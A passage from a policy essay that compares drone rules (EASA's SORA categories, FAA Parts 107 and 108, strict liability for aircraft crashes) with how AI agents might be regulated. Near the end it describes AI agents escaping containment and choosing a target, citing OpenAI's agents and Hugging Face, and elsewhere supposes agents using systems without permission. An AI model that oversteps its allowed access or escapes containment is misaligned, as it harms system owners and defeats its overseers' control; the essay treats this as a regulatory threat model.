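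Autonomy moves a flight out of the open category, but it does not add to the SORA score. An autonomous drone over a desert can therefore get a lower assurance level than a piloted one over a suburb. Autonomy can still make approval harder, because the operator has to assign the pilot's usual responsibilities for every phase of the flight, and EASA has extra guidance for novel or complex designs with little operating history, even at assurance level II.

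The test coding agent would fail the open category's requirements even if the engineer had a stop button, because the engineer leaves it alone overnight. The pilot of an open-category drone must keep watching it and be able to intervene. An AI law could require both for its lightest tier. These conditions are simpler than an autonomy scale with five or six levels, like the one for cars, and a company could not meet them just by adding a button.

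### Parts 107 and 108

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates most commercial drones under Part 107, a rule dating from 2016. The rule covers drones under 55 pounds, which must generally stay below 400 feet and within the pilot's sight. The pilot has to pass a test, but the drone needs no airworthiness certificate. According to the law firm Knobbe Martens, the FAA amended the rule in 2021 to allow some flights over people.

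Flying beyond the pilot's sight requires an individual waiver. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* argues that this is a serious limitation after disasters, when the area to inspect may stretch for dozens of miles. In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, which would replace case-by-case permission with standard rules. According to AirData, a drone software company, the proposal would cover drones of up to 1,320 pounds and apply to organizations instead of individual pilots. Flights would have to stay at or below 400 feet and start from access-controlled sites, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that drones still could not carry people.

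The proposal would let a company run a small operation under a permit, which for deliveries would allow up to 100 active drones of no more than 55 pounds each. Larger or riskier operations would need a certificate and a formal safety management system. In both cases, the drone's manufacturer would declare that it meets standards the FAA has accepted, instead of getting a traditional type certificate.

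The cap on fleet size helps limit total deaths. SORA's target limits only deaths per flight hour, so the total can grow with the number of flights. If 1,000 drones each flew 2,000 hours a year and just met the target, they would kill about two people a year. Total harm matters even more for AI, because a developer can run millions of copies of a model. A law that limited only the risk per job could allow a great deal of harm from a widely used agent.

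Part 108 would also treat autonomy as fairly normal. Pilot Institute, a training company, describes it as a framework for autonomous flight with minimal human supervision. The EU keeps autonomous flights out of its least regulated category, while the FAA would accept heavily automated flights and make the organization responsible for them.

The FAA missed President Trump's February 1, 2026, deadline for the final rule, DroneXL (2026) reported in June. As of December 3, the rule was still under White House review, which began on July 10, and the statutory deadline was December 7 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

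Under the most disputed provision, crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position electronically would sometimes have to yield to drones, though not when using an airport or in the busiest airspace. Owners of older planes would have to buy equipment or keep out of the drones' way. AI agents raise a similar question. A law could require them to avoid systems they have no permission to use, or it could leave it to every small business to put up a machine-readable "keep out" sign. The first rule seems fairer, because the agent's operator chose to create the risk.

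### When a plane falls on a house

Many American states once made aircraft owners strictly liable for damage on the ground, under a 1922 model law with an exception if the victim was at fault. The reasoning was that people on the ground, unlike passengers, have not chosen to take the risk of flight and can hardly avoid a falling plane.

As flying became common, courts moved toward negligence. The drafters withdrew their model law in 1943, and many states repealed their versions. The Second Restatement still kept strict liability for ground damage in a separate section, 520A. Washington's highest court declined to follow that section in *Crosby v. Cox Aircraft* (1987), a case about a plane that came down on a garage in Seattle. The court reasoned that flying was now an ordinary activity that people could make safe with reasonable care. A few states, including New Jersey, kept strict liability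 by statute.

American courts retreated from strict liability for ground damage as planes became common, but they did not have to. Britain keeps strict liability in its Civil Aviation Act 1982 and still has a large aviation industry. A homeowner whose house is hit by a plane is in the same position whether planes are rare or common. If American courts treat AI agents as they treated planes, any strict liability they impose may fade as agents spread, even though more people will then be exposed to the risk. A legislature that wants strict liability to last should put it in a statute.

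### What AI regulators could borrow

The drone rules give AI regulators a model that requires little by default and more proof as the possible harm grows. They also reward companies for reducing the danger. DJI, the largest drone maker, has sold camera drones weighing just under 250 grams since 2019, almost certainly because of weight thresholds in drone laws. This is a fairly good way to avoid stricter rules, since a lighter drone does less damage when it hits someone. A car company that stays at level 2 to avoid a permit does not necessarily make its car safer.

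EASA is now considering loosening some of its thresholds and tightening others. About 70 percent of authorizations in the specific category are for low-risk urban flights within the pilot's sight, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA seeks industry feedback on simplifying authorisation rules for low risk operations*, and EASA thinks many of these belong in the open category. DroneXL (2026) reported that EASA has also drafted a rule that would lower the threshold for registration and training from 250 grams to 100. The training change would matter more than the registration change, because most people who fly small camera drones already have to register. An AI regulator could use its own records in the same way to find unnecessary approvals.

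The scheme works because regulators can measure what makes a drone dangerous. They can weigh it, look up its top speed and count the people who live under its route. For the coding agent, the nearest equivalents might be how many systems its passwords open, how much money it can spend, and whether someone can restore what it deletes. A regulator could measure all of these, and an agent limited to two backed-up servers should face lighter rules than one with access to a whole company. But nobody has a table that converts these measurements into expected harm.

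SORA's scores also count only deaths, partly because authorities record them reliably. EASA leaves financial loss, cyberattacks and damage to critical infrastructure to separate assessments. These are the main harms a coding agent could cause, so an AI version of SORA would have to start with them.

Containment would be the hardest part of SORA to copy. A drone that flies away can travel only a limited distance, and SORA assumes that it goes in a random direction, so the operator can use the average population of the surrounding area. An agent that reaches the internet has no distance limit, and it may choose its target, as OpenAI's agents chose Hugging Face. A regulator should therefore judge an agent's containment by the most valuable target it could reach, not the average one.
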